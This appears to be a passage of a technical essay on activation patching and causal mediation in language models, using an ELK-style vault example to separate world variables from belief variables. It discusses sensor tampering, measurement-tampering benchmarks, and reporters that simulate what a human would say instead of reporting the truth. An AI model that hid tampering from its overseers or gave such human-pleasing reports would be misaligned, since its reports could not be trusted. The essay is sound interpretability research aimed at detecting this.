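| Frozen picture | z1 | from the base run | R(z1, W(z0)) | −1.5 |
| Moved picture | z0 | from the changed run | R(z0, W(z1)) | 1 |

Subtracting the base score from each of the other three scores gives the total effect for the changed run, the pure direct effect for the frozen-picture run and the pure indirect effect for the moved-picture run. The moved picture has to come from the changed run because the picture's activations on the source night may also reflect that nobody entered the vault, which has nothing to do with changing Z.

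The choice of source night matters because different replacements test different things. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-", with various numbers, and studied two heads that seemed to help it recognise that it had just read a number. Normally, the model continued with another number 88.1 percent of the time. Adding random noise to the input of one head or the other reduced this to 82.5 or 83.9 percent. When the researchers instead replaced the input with one from a prompt containing a different number, the rate was 88.0 or 88.3 percent. The noise disrupted the recognition of numbers in general, while the replacement changed only which number was in the prompt. In the vault example, random noise in Z might make the model worse at predicting guards of any kind, and the researcher could mistake this for a separate route.

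Averaging can hide a route because opposite effects cancel. If changing Z with the picture frozen raises R by 1 on half of the nights and lowers it by 1 on the others, the average direct effect is zero, but the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures that don't cancel, though they also note that cancellation over a balanced set of prompts can remove irrelevant effects, such as a bias toward common words. To test whether Z acts only through the picture, it is safest to report both averages.

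The average size can never be negative, so it must be compared with the controls. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, used such a control on GPT-2 small. When they removed the paths they had linked to a particular language skill, between 325 and 622 for each skill, the model almost always failed to produce its original next token. Removing 500 random paths did much less damage. However, a random direction is a rather weak control, because it lies nearly at a right angle to most directions the model uses, and two nights may hardly differ along it. The researcher should therefore move the activation as far along the random direction as she did along Z, and give more weight to the comparison with unrelated facts.

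### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers patch in two directions. To test whether an activation is enough to produce the right answer, they start with a run that gives the wrong answer and restore that activation from a run that gives the right one. They can also start with a run that gives the right answer and corrupt one activation, which tests whether the right answer depends on it.

Suppose a model predicts "yes" if either Z or the picture indicates a diamond. In the theft case, restoring the picture alone changes the answer to "yes". In the quiet-night case, corrupting the picture alone changes nothing, because Z still indicates a diamond. If the model predicts "yes" only when both indicate a diamond, restoring the picture alone changes nothing in the theft case, and corrupting it alone changes the answer to "no" in the quiet-night case.

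The four runs contain both tests. Going from the base run to the moved-picture run restores the picture and adds 3 points in the invented model. Going from the changed run to the frozen-picture run corrupts the picture and subtracts 4 points. The 3 points are the pure indirect effect, the 4 points are the total indirect effect, and the interaction is the difference between them. Researchers have measured interactions of this kind in GPT-2, so the choice between restoring and corrupting also matters in practice.

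Path patching can miss a route in a similar way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. A list of just over half the components fully explains the output, even though the omitted components do the same thing. A separate route could likewise push toward a different output without changing the result, as long as the picture's effect is stronger.

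### Writing the events down first

The experiment is easier with a model that generates text. In this version, also constructed for the vault example, the model reads the record of the night, writes a sentence such as "The screen will show an empty pedestal", and then predicts what the guard will say. W is now the written sentence. The researcher runs the model with Z at z0 and at z1 to get two sentences, then inserts each sentence into each run to get the same four combinations.

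The researcher can read this W without having to find activations that carry it. She can also write sentences that neither run produced, so she can easily test controlled direct effects with many different pictures.

But fixing the sentence doesn't fix the model's own forecast of the picture. The record is still in the prompt, so the model can work out the picture again while it predicts the guard's answer. If changing Z alters this second forecast and the answer changes as a result, the text version will count the change as direct. Deleting the record would prevent this, but it would also remove other information the model might need to predict the guard's answer, such as the hour or the guard's eyesight. The sentence can also leave out something the guard would notice, such as a shadow on the pedestal, or include too much. If the model writes "The diamond is gone, so the screen will show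 an empty pedestal", the sentence gives the diamond's location as well as the picture, and can hide a separate route.

The activation version has the same two weaknesses in another form. The direct effect will look larger if the researcher misses some of the activations that carry the picture, and smaller if the chosen activations also carry other information. But this version uses the forecast that the model computes, whereas written reasoning sometimes contains justifications that don't reflect the computation behind an answer (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*).

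Experiments by Li and colleagues give some idea of how much of a model's computation passes through its written steps. The researchers trained models to solve school mathematics problems, some with written reasoning and some with a series of internal states that are never turned into words. They divided the reasoning into up to six steps, changed the state at one step, and measured how much this altered the probabilities for the correct answer at each later step. The strongest influence was usually on the next step in written reasoning, while in unwritten reasoning the influence often skipped steps, sometimes going directly from an early step to the last. This is mildly encouraging for the text version, since most of the later computation may well pass through a written forecast. But Li and colleagues changed activations instead of holding words fixed, and even the models with written reasoning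 showed some influence between distant steps.

### Patches that open unused pathways

A patch can produce the expected answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines two of them:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

Output = 2h2 + h3 = x

The value h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value h2 could affect the output but is always zero. The input affects the output only through h3.

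A researcher could also patch the direction halfway between h1 and h2, taking its value from a run with an input of 5 and putting it into a run with an input of 1. The two runs differ along this direction because h1 differs, and the patch adds half of that difference to h1 and half to h2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 would also give 5. If she judged the patch by its output, she would conclude that she had found where the network stores x, but the patch changed the output by switching on h2.

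Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers looked for that information with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it changes the output in the desired way. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

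| Patch | Direction in an MLP | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the equivalent of h1. An MLP compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so its output weights map at least three quarters of the dimensions to zero. The residual stream has no such part, so the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect the three most relevant attention heads. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the entire MLP slightly increased the correct name's lead. The search could find a direction with a stronger effect even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices.

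Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the test to h3 in the small network, which everyone agrees the network uses to compute its output. The output weights also cancel part of h3's direction. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h3. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which makes success unsurprising.

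Makelov and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say the distinction between the three hidden values in their small network is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can swap their roles. For the names task, they tested their directions on names and sentences that they had not used in the search. They also argue that a single component that consistently removes half of the lead is significant, since three like it would change the answer.

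The objection about h3 is right, and removing the disconnected part isn't enough to show that a direction is illusory. But the objection doesn't explain the −8 percent result. Patching the whole hidden layer of the small network changes the output to 5, whereas patching the whole MLP in GPT-2 doesn't move the answer towards the other name. Either the MLP isn't carrying the information, or it contains two signals that cancel, which Makelov and colleagues think is unlikely. The two groups agree on the practical result. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, it succeeded in 70 percent of cases in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP.

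In the vault example, if the researcher searches for a direction that changes the guard's predicted answer while the picture stays fixed, she may well find one, but it may run through a pathway the model never uses. It is better to identify Z using the diamond's actual location, without using R, and to test it on new nights. She should also patch the whole component that contains Z. If she uses a search, she should also run it on a network with random weights.

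### States the network never produces

Patching along even a good direction can produce activations unlike the network's natural ones, because a patched run combines activations from different runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a disc. Suppose a network's natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1. One run has the activation (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). A patch that takes the first coordinate from the first run and the second coordinate from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They also measured three common methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three produce activations further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other.

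Some of these departures are harmless. If the later weights cancel the difference, or if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, the rest of the computation may be exactly the same. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. Their example is a network that sums three units and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive. Natural members of class A activate the first or second unit, but never the third. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to a member of class B. For one of the two kinds of B input, the sum rises from 0 to 0.5 and the network assigns it to A, but the entire increase comes from the third unit. The patch therefore changes the classification without revealing anything about how the network normally recognises A.

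A patch's departure from natural activations can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add another layer and a context signal to the same network. When the signal is weak, the network still assigns the patched input to class A. At a strength of 0.75, it assigns that input to a third class, whereas a natural input would switch only if the signal exceeded 1. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their patches depart from natural activations and to repeat the patches in different contexts.

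In the vault example, both hybrid runs have natural counterparts. The frozen-picture run matches the night of the replayed footage, and the moved-picture run matches the night of the photograph. A researcher can run the model on such nights and compare its activations and predicted answers with those of the hybrids. If the model was trained only on nights when the camera worked, there is nothing to compare the hybrids with, and a direct effect may only be the model's reaction to a combination absent from its training data.

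Grant and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. During the search for a direction, they add a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departures from natural activations without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data with two known variables, using the penalty alone reduced the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The remedy needs natural examples of each combination of values, so for the vault it would again require nights when the picture was wrong. Smaller departures may also still be harmful, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell which ones are.

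### Following whole paths

If the pure direct effect isn't zero, the researcher will want to find where the separate route runs. Patching one connection at a time locates it only roughly, because the change spreads through every later part of the network.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), follow one complete path from input to output. At each part along the path, they calculate how much its output would change if only the message from the previous part changed:

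Change in output = f(x + change in input) − f(x),

where x is everything the part normally receives. They pass this change to the next part on the path and to nothing else, and add the last change to the final residual stream. Each path thus gets its own score. For the vault, a researcher could start at Z instead of the input and keep only the paths that avoid the picture's activations.

On the task with Mary and John, the method recovered 97.5 percent of the components but only 47.6 percent of the connections in the circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand in GPT-2 small. A public benchmark measures how well the selected connections preserve the model's performance on that task. The method scored 2.24, close to the 2.30 of the best method, which patches connections one by one. On the larger Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.35 on the same task, compared with 1.63 for the best method.

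Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few connections in the larger model. The number of paths grows exponentially with network size, so they search backwards from the output and extend a path only while its effect exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more connections, but the computation required also grows exponentially, and they consider the present version unsuitable for much larger models.

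Chen and colleagues try to separate paths by splitting up the network itself. They object that path patching still replaces the activation of a component or connection, which several paths may share. An MLP is the main obstacle, because its response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each. They therefore write the response to an attention output a and the rest of the stream x as

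mlp(a + x) = mlp(a) + mlp(x) + compensation,

and divide each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 components, some of which are compensation terms. This reproduces the layer's output exactly. But the compensation term is an interaction under another name, since it is whatever remains when two inputs act together, and the paths that Chen and colleagues extract don't pass through it. The same difficulty would arise in the vault: the effects of the individual paths around the picture need not add up to the pure direct effect.

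## What results would tell a world variable from a belief variable?

A researcher who can change Z while holding the picture fixed still needs to know what result to expect from each kind of variable. We assume for now that W contains everything the guard perceives and that she has found all the activations that carry W, since any effect of Z through a missing part would look like a direct effect.

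The vault's causal graph also needs a few more arrows. The picture determines what the guard believes. His belief and his willingness to tell the truth both affect what he says. His belief also affects what he does later, such as whether he locks the vault at the end of his shift, when nobody is watching.

### Five candidates

The base case is a quiet night. The researcher changes Z from "diamond in place" to "diamond gone", or makes the equivalent change to another candidate. The table follows from the vault's arrows, and no published experiment has tested all of it.

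| What Z stands for | Picture (W) | Scale (U) | Answer (R), picture held | Locking the vault, picture held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World: the diamond is in place | changes | changes | same | same |
| Evidence: the camera shows a diamond | changes | same | same | same |
| Belief: the guard thinks the diamond is in place | same | same | changes | changes |
| Willingness: the guard will speak truly | same | same | changes | same |
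| Mixture of world and belief | changes | changes | changes | changes |

Each row comes from following the arrows out of the variable. The diamond affects the scale and the picture, but it can affect the guard's answer only through the picture, so it has no effect on his answer when the picture is held fixed. The guard's belief comes after the picture, so changing it can't alter the picture or the scale, but it can still alter his answer when the picture is held fixed. The mixture is a single direction that carries both the diamond and the belief. A probe could easily find such a direction if the two agreed on every night in its training data.

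The table assumes that the camera works. If a photograph already covers the lens, changing a world variable moves the scale and nothing else.

It also assumes that nothing the guard believes can affect the diamond. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who breaks this assumption. He tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. If the model has learned how such robbers behave, changing "the guard will notice" will change whether the theft happens, and a belief variable will move the scale. So the record should state what the robber did, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from his motives. Researchers also can't identify the world variable by looking for whichever one the network computes first, because once the robber has tampered with the camera, it is settled that the guard will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the diamond will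 be stolen.

Every "same" in the table needs a control. If the network works out the scale's reading in layer 6 and the researcher changes Z in layer 8, the predicted reading will stay the same whatever Z stands for. She should first find a change at layer 8 that alters the predicted reading, such as copying in the whole layer from a run on a theft.

### The camera shows a diamond

It is tempting to look only at the direct effect, and to conclude that Z stands for the diamond if the effect is zero. A small invented model shows why this fails. Let every variable be 1 or 0, with 1 for the quiet night's value:

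Picture = diamond

Scale = diamond

Belief = picture

R = 4 × belief − 2

On the quiet night R is 2, a clear "yes". Setting the diamond to 0 changes the picture, the belief and the answer, and R falls to −2. If the picture is held at 1 while the diamond is set to 0, R stays at 2. The total effect is −4 and the direct effect is zero, so all of the effect goes through the picture.

Now suppose that Z stands for "the camera shows a diamond". Setting it to 0 empties the pedestal on the screen, and R falls to −2. If we hold the picture fixed, R stays at 2. These effects are the same as before, because both variables affect the guard only through the picture. Testing more pictures won't distinguish the two variables, because the direct effect is zero for every picture.

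The scale can distinguish the world variable from the evidence variable because it responds to the event but isn't part of the evidence. Its predicted reading falls to zero when the researcher changes the world variable, but stays at the full weight when she changes the evidence variable.

Mixing up these two variables would be a serious mistake. On the night of the photograph, the evidence variable has the value "diamond", so anyone who used it to check whether the diamond was safe would get the same wrong answer as the guard.

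One scale may not be enough, because a thief could leave a stone of the same weight. A network could also have a variable for "all the instruments read as they should". That variable would change the predictions of the picture and the scale together and have no direct effect on the answer, so it would be mistaken for a world variable.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault in which this happens. Each input is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber then take turns to act, and the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one example the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. The hardness measurement does so because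 a rock just as hard remains, and the other two do so because the protector has rewritten their code.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they expect that a capable enough system could fool them all. The researcher in this experiment has an easier job than the vault's designer because she only needs the model's predictions of unseen outcomes, not instruments to detect them. She can ask what a jeweller would find on opening the vault, or whether the thief could sell the diamond the next day. Changing a variable for the instruments should not change these predictions. However many predictions she tests, some variable other than the diamond's may also fit the results, but the more she tests, the more of the diamond's consequences that variable has to match.

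A researcher can also use unseen outcomes to distinguish the diamond from other facts about the world. Whether a photograph covers the lens is a fact about the vault, not about what anyone perceives. But a variable for this fact gives the same results as an evidence variable, because it changes the picture and not the scale. To recognise it as a world variable, the researcher needs an unseen outcome that depends on the lens, such as whether a cleaner finds glue there.

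### What the guard thinks and what he is willing to say

Belief, willingness, and whether the guard is looking at the screen at all each affect the answer while the picture and the scale stay the same. Real models have something like the last variable. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes is in the other's container. If the story said that he couldn't see the other person's actions, the model answered "unknown". But when the researchers replaced the activations at the sentence about who can see whom with activations from a story in which he could see, at any layer from about 10 to 23, the model named the drink. The patch left the sentences about the drinks alone, so it changed the predicted belief without changing the event.

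Repeating the change with a different picture helps to tell these variables apart. A sleeping guard is less likely to say "yes" on a quiet night and less likely to say "no" after a theft in plain view, whereas the belief that the diamond is gone can only push the answer toward "no". A guard who lies by always saying the opposite of what he thinks will answer "no" on the quiet night and "yes" after the theft.

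But most lies are harder to tell apart from a change in belief. Suppose the guard is part of an insurance swindle and says that the diamond is gone whatever he sees. In the invented model, switching on the swindle lowers R from 2 to −2 on the quiet night and leaves it at −2 after a theft. Changing his belief to "gone" does the same, so no experiment on this answer alone can distinguish the swindle from the belief.

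The guard's later actions can show whether he believes the vault is empty. A guard who thinks it is empty has little reason to lock it, while a swindler who knows that the diamond is inside will lock it when he leaves. The test should use an action that the guard gains nothing by faking. Calling the police would be a poor test, since a careful swindler would call them too.

Language models can be bad at predicting what people will do, even when they correctly identify what those people believe. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) presents 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who lack some important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, and whether she will pay for the chips or report them. GPT-4o-mini was right about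 awareness in 93.0 percent of the stories and about behaviour in 40.6 percent. Claude-3-Haiku's figures were 87.2 and 23.6 percent. GPT-5 scored above 95 percent on awareness but at least 30 points lower on behaviour. The best result on behaviour was 84.1 percent, by o1-preview. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Each question about behaviour had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. A score of 23.6 percent means that the model usually picked what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, so it was predicting her behaviour from the state of the chips and not from her beliefs about them. In the vault, a model like this would predict that the guard leaves the vault unlocked because the diamond is gone, even though he has been watching a picture of it all night. A world variable would then affect the guard's later actions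 with the picture held fixed, and a belief variable might not affect them at all, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table.

The test therefore needs a positive control. Before changing Z, the researcher should give the model two ordinary stories that differ only in what the guard saw on the screen, and check that it predicts a different action in each. If it doesn't, she can't conclude anything about Z when changing it leaves the predicted action the same.

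A prompt can sometimes improve the prediction. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised the mental state in 99.4 percent of the SimpleToM stories but correctly predicted the behaviour in only 28.9 percent. Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised correct behaviour predictions to 63.2 percent. Adding a few steps of training on an answered question from a similar story raised them to 69.7 percent. In the vault experiment, a reminder written by the researcher could spoil the result by supplying the belief she is trying to change. It would be safer to have the model write the reminder in each run, after the change to Z.

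According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' representations of the true state of a story are fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs shift with prompt changes that should make no difference. A direction that acts as a belief variable under one wording may have no effect under another, so the researcher should try several wordings before ruling it out.

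### Holding the picture fixed as a kind of tampering

With the quiet night as the base, z0 is "diamond in place" and z1 is "diamond gone". R(z1, W(z0)) is the model's prediction of what the guard will say when the diamond is gone but everything he perceives is as it would be if the diamond were still there. This is sensor tampering, as when a thief puts a photograph over the lens.

The match with a real theft is useful because, as *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) notes, no real-world experiment can observe a nested counterfactual directly.

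Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) show in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* how an ordinary event can give a nested counterfactual a meaning. Smoking causes heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. The nested counterfactual is the rate of heart attacks people would have if they smoked but had the blood pressure of people who don't. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and that the other toxins in a cigarette don't affect blood pressure. Then people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes meet that condition, and a trial of those cigarettes could show that a prediction of that rate is wrong.

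Like the nicotine-free cigarette, the photograph separates two things that normally go together, in this case what the camera receives and where the diamond is. The rest of this check is again derived for the vault example. The researcher keeps the picture fixed, sets Z to "gone" and records the predicted answer. She then gives the unaltered model a written record of a night when a thief covers the lens with a photograph and takes the diamond. If Z is a world variable and the patch does what she intends, the two predictions should agree.

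Unlike the quiet night's record, the written record will mention a thief and a ladder, and the model may lower its prediction of "yes" merely because thieves and missing diamonds tend to appear together. So she should write a second record in which the thief covers the lens but leaves the diamond where it is. The picture is the same in both records, so the difference between the two predicted answers measures the effect of the diamond alone, without a patch.

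Here are three cases with numbers. The first is the invented model from before, with R = 4 × belief − 2. In the second, the model has also learned a shortcut that subtracts 1.5 points whenever the diamond is gone. In the third, the model has no shortcut, but the researcher's Z is a mixture, so her patch also changes the guard's belief to "gone".

| Case | Quiet night | Z set to "gone", picture held | Photograph, diamond left | Photograph, diamond taken |
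|---|---|---|---|---|
| World variable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| World variable, model with a shortcut | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mixture of world and belief | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

With the shortcut, the patched run gives 4 × 1 − 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The direct effect is therefore −1.5, and a researcher using the table of expected results might reject Z as a mixture. But the unaltered model also loses 1.5 points between the two photograph nights. It predicts that the fooled guard is less likely to say "yes" (62 percent instead of 88, if "yes" and "no" are the only answers), although he has no way of knowing that anything is wrong. Z is therefore still a good variable for the diamond, even though the model predicts guards rather badly.

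For the mixture, the direct effect is −4, but there is no effect in the ordinary records. The model does predict that a photograph will fool the guard. The patch produced the "no" by changing the guard's belief, which a theft behind a photograph would have left unchanged. Another kind of bad patch could also cause this mismatch, so the mismatch proves only that the intervention did more than remove the diamond.

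Agreement between the patched and ordinary runs is more convincing if their other predictions match too. Both runs should predict that the scale will read zero and the guard will lock the vault. An evidence variable would fail this test because changing it has no effect when the picture is held fixed. The patched run would therefore predict that the scale will show full weight.

The check requires a model that can predict the consequences of tampering. Work by Roger and colleagues suggests that the model doesn't need to be large. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters to predict the three measurements, and tested it on programs they had written, including many in which tampering made all three measurements look right. Its AUROC was 0.97 for the individual measurements and 0.93 for whether all three would indicate a diamond. Those programs would be a convenient source of ordinary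 inputs, but they contain no guard, so a researcher would have to add a person who reads the printed measurements and reports on them.

For some thefts, no photograph gives the right comparison. Suppose lifting the diamond starts a machine that draws enough power to dim the guard's screen and make his desk lamp flicker. R(z1, W(z0)) requires the power to drop for the lamp but not for the screen, and covering the lens can't do that. The drop in power is a recanting witness. Robins and colleagues prove that their approach and the nested counterfactuals are closely linked unless there is a recanting witness. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) similarly concludes that splitting a treatment into parts no longer isolates the route through the mediator when something the treatment changes affects both the mediator and the outcome. In such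 cases, the patched and ordinary predictions may differ even if the researcher has found the right Z. She can avoid the problem by choosing simpler thefts or by including the lamp in W.

### Two worlds with the same picture

After its 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways to get honest answers out of a predictor. The two photograph nights resemble an example in its *ELK prize results*, where the predicted video is the same whether the diamond is safe or someone has stolen it and hacked the camera.

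| World | Predicted video | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| Camera hacked, diamond stolen | diamond | "yes" | "no" |

The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds because the video is the same, while the direct translator's answers differ because the predictor's own information about the diamond differs. The human simulator also considers the actions that led to the video, so the example needs a hack that people wouldn't recognise from a list of those actions.

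In terms of routes, the human simulator's answer depends on the diamond only through the picture, just like the guard's. The direct translator's answer has a separate route. Setting a world variable to "gone" with the picture held should therefore leave the guard's predicted answer at "yes" and change an honest reporter's answer to "no". A direct effect of zero is the right result for a forecast of what someone will say, and the wrong result for an answer about the diamond. A researcher who runs the test has to know which of the two she is measuring. (Rewarding reporters for being sensitive to such changes looks like an obvious way to train honest ones, but a reporter can be sensitive without being honest.)

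Another example from the contest uses a series of worlds instead of a pair. A robber steals the diamond while putting up a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes one second to go up on his first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. On the tenth, it goes up between two frames of the video, and nobody watching can tell. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts and a safe diamond in the tenth. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost nothing in the vault differs between the two.

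Before patching anything, a researcher could use such a series to screen candidates by reading the value of Z on all ten nights. A world variable should stay at "gone" throughout. An evidence variable or a belief variable should jump between the ninth night and the tenth, when the guard's predicted answer changes but the scale's reading doesn't. If Z is a mixture of world and belief, it should move only part of the way.

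## Which pathways must be assumed, and what happens if the list is wrong?

An effect of Z on the guard's answer counts as direct if it doesn't pass through any of the outcomes listed in W. If W leaves out an outcome, an effect that passes through that outcome can be mistaken for a direct one.

Suppose the guard watches the screen and can also hear an alarm. C is 1 if the picture shows the diamond and 0 if it shows an empty pedestal. A is 1 if the alarm stays silent and 0 if it rings. Leaving out a constant, which cancels in every difference, the model predicts his answer with

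R = 2C + A

When Z changes from "diamond gone" (0) to "diamond in place" (1), C and A both change from 0 to 1.

| Held at its base value | R before | R after | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| picture | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| picture and alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who leaves the alarm off her list of pathways will find that a third of the effect is direct. She may conclude that the model has learned a shortcut, or that Z partly stands for the guard's belief. She can't detect the omission from her results, because the patch itself worked correctly.

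In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe the same thing in general terms: removing a variable from a causal graph links its causes directly to its effects. Their example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes how far the first exceeds the second (or zero), how far the second exceeds the first (or zero), and the sum of the two numbers, then outputs half the total of these three values. For 5 and 3, the hidden values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The inputs reach the output only through these hidden values. If we leave the sum out of the graph, each input gains a direct arrow to the output. Both graphs describe the network correctly, so whether an input has a direct arrow to the output depends on which variables the graph includes.

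Omitting a pathway from the list can also hide a real separate route. If the model's equation were R = 2C + A − Z, holding the picture fixed would leave an effect of +1 through the alarm and −1 through the separate route, so the apparent direct effect would be zero.

Putting everything on the list is no safer. Suppose the model adds half a point to the guard's "yes" when the scale reads full weight. The guard never sees the scale, so this is a shortcut the researcher wants to find. But if she includes the scale in W and holds it fixed, her results won't show the shortcut.

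The researcher should therefore base the list on what the guard can perceive, and settle it before she measures any direct effect. Otherwise she can keep adding outcomes until the direct effect disappears. She can test whether the model uses the alarm by comparing its predicted answers for two ordinary records that differ only in whether the alarm works, which requires no patch.

### Outcomes the researcher holds only partly

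A complete list is not enough if the patch holds its entries badly. Suppose the activations that the researcher freezes carry 80 percent of the change in the picture. The other 20 percent still reaches the guard's answer, where it is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, and these look like a direct effect. In a linear model, the leak from each outcome is

(1 − share held) × (effect of the outcome on R) × (change in the outcome).

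She can estimate the share by asking the model, with the patch in place, what the screen will show. If its score for "diamond" still moves by a fifth of the usual amount, the leak alone would produce a direct effect of 0.4, so an effect of that size isn't evidence of a separate route. But even if the score doesn't move, there could still be a leak, because the network may hold a second copy of the picture that affects the model's prediction of the guard's answer but not its description of the screen.

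A description of the picture can also be too coarse. "The screen shows a diamond" covers both a sharp picture and a faint one. Suppose R is 4 × clarity − 2, and a sharp picture has a clarity of 1. If changing Z fades the picture to 0.6, R falls from 2 to 0.4, though the screen still shows a diamond. A researcher who holds only that description fixed will count all 1.6 points as direct, although the drop came through the picture. Geiger and colleagues discuss how finely a variable should divide its values, and borrow a philosopher's example of a description that is too fine. If a bird is trained to peck at anything red, saying that crimson makes it peck is misleading, because it would peck at scarlet too.

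### Beliefs that change later events

So far the guard has only watched and answered. Real people act on what they believe, and their actions are physical events.

Suppose the guard walks to the vault and looks through a peephole whenever he comes to think the diamond is gone. His answer in the morning depends on his final belief, with R = 4 × belief − 2. On a quiet night, R is 2. The researcher now changes his belief at 3 a.m. to "gone". He looks, sees the diamond, and still answers "yes" in the morning, so the total effect is zero. If she holds the view through the peephole at its base value, which is no view, he never learns of his mistake and R falls to −2. The pure direct effect is therefore −4, and an interaction of +4 cancels it. The pure indirect effect is zero, because seeing the diamond doesn't change the guard's belief if he already thinks it is there.

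This belief variable changes what the guard sees, which a belief variable could not do when he stayed in his chair. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would miss this.

Giving each variable a time makes the analysis tractable because no effect runs backwards. The picture at 3:00 affects the guard's belief at 3:00, which affects whether he is at the peephole at 3:05, which affects his belief at 3:06. If the researcher merges all the views into one "picture" and all the beliefs into one "belief", each causes the other. Holding "the picture" fixed then blocks the belief's consequences as well as its causes. Geiger and colleagues note that merging variables can create such loops even when the detailed graph has none.

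The guard's answer is a physical event too. It makes a sound, a recorder may store it, and the owner may turn pale. None of these can count as W, because the activations that predict the recording, for example, probably also predict the answer. Freezing them would freeze R, and every Z would seem to have no direct effect on R.

| Event | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Picture on the screen, alarm | W | The guard perceives it before he answers |
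| Scale's reading | U | He cannot perceive it before he answers |
| View through the peephole | W, with its own time | He perceives it, but his earlier belief decides whether he looks |
| Note he writes at 4:00 and rereads in the morning | W, with its own time | He perceives it, but his earlier belief decides what it says |
| Locking the vault after his shift | neither, but useful as a separate test of belief | It happens after the answer |
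| Recording of his answer, the owner's reaction | neither | The answer causes it |

How to treat the two events with their own times depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether Z acts only through physical events should hold these two events fixed along with the rest. If she wants to recognise a belief variable, it is simpler to use records in which the guard is locked in his office and can do nothing until someone asks him.

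### Context that affects both the picture and the answer

Some facts about a night affect both W and R although Z has no influence on them. Late at night, for instance, the vault may be too dark for the camera to show the diamond, and a drowsy guard may be less ready to say "yes". Let H be 1 early in the evening and 0 late at night, and suppose that

C = Z × H

R = 2C + 2H

Z has no separate route here. Suppose early and late nights are equally common, and the diamond is in place on half of each. A researcher who doesn't want to patch anything might select the nights when the picture shows no diamond, and compare the predicted answers according to whether the diamond is really there. If it is there, the hour must be late, so R is 0. If it is gone, the hour may be early or late, and R averages 1. The diamond's presence therefore appears to have a direct effect of −1, entirely because of how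 she selected the nights.

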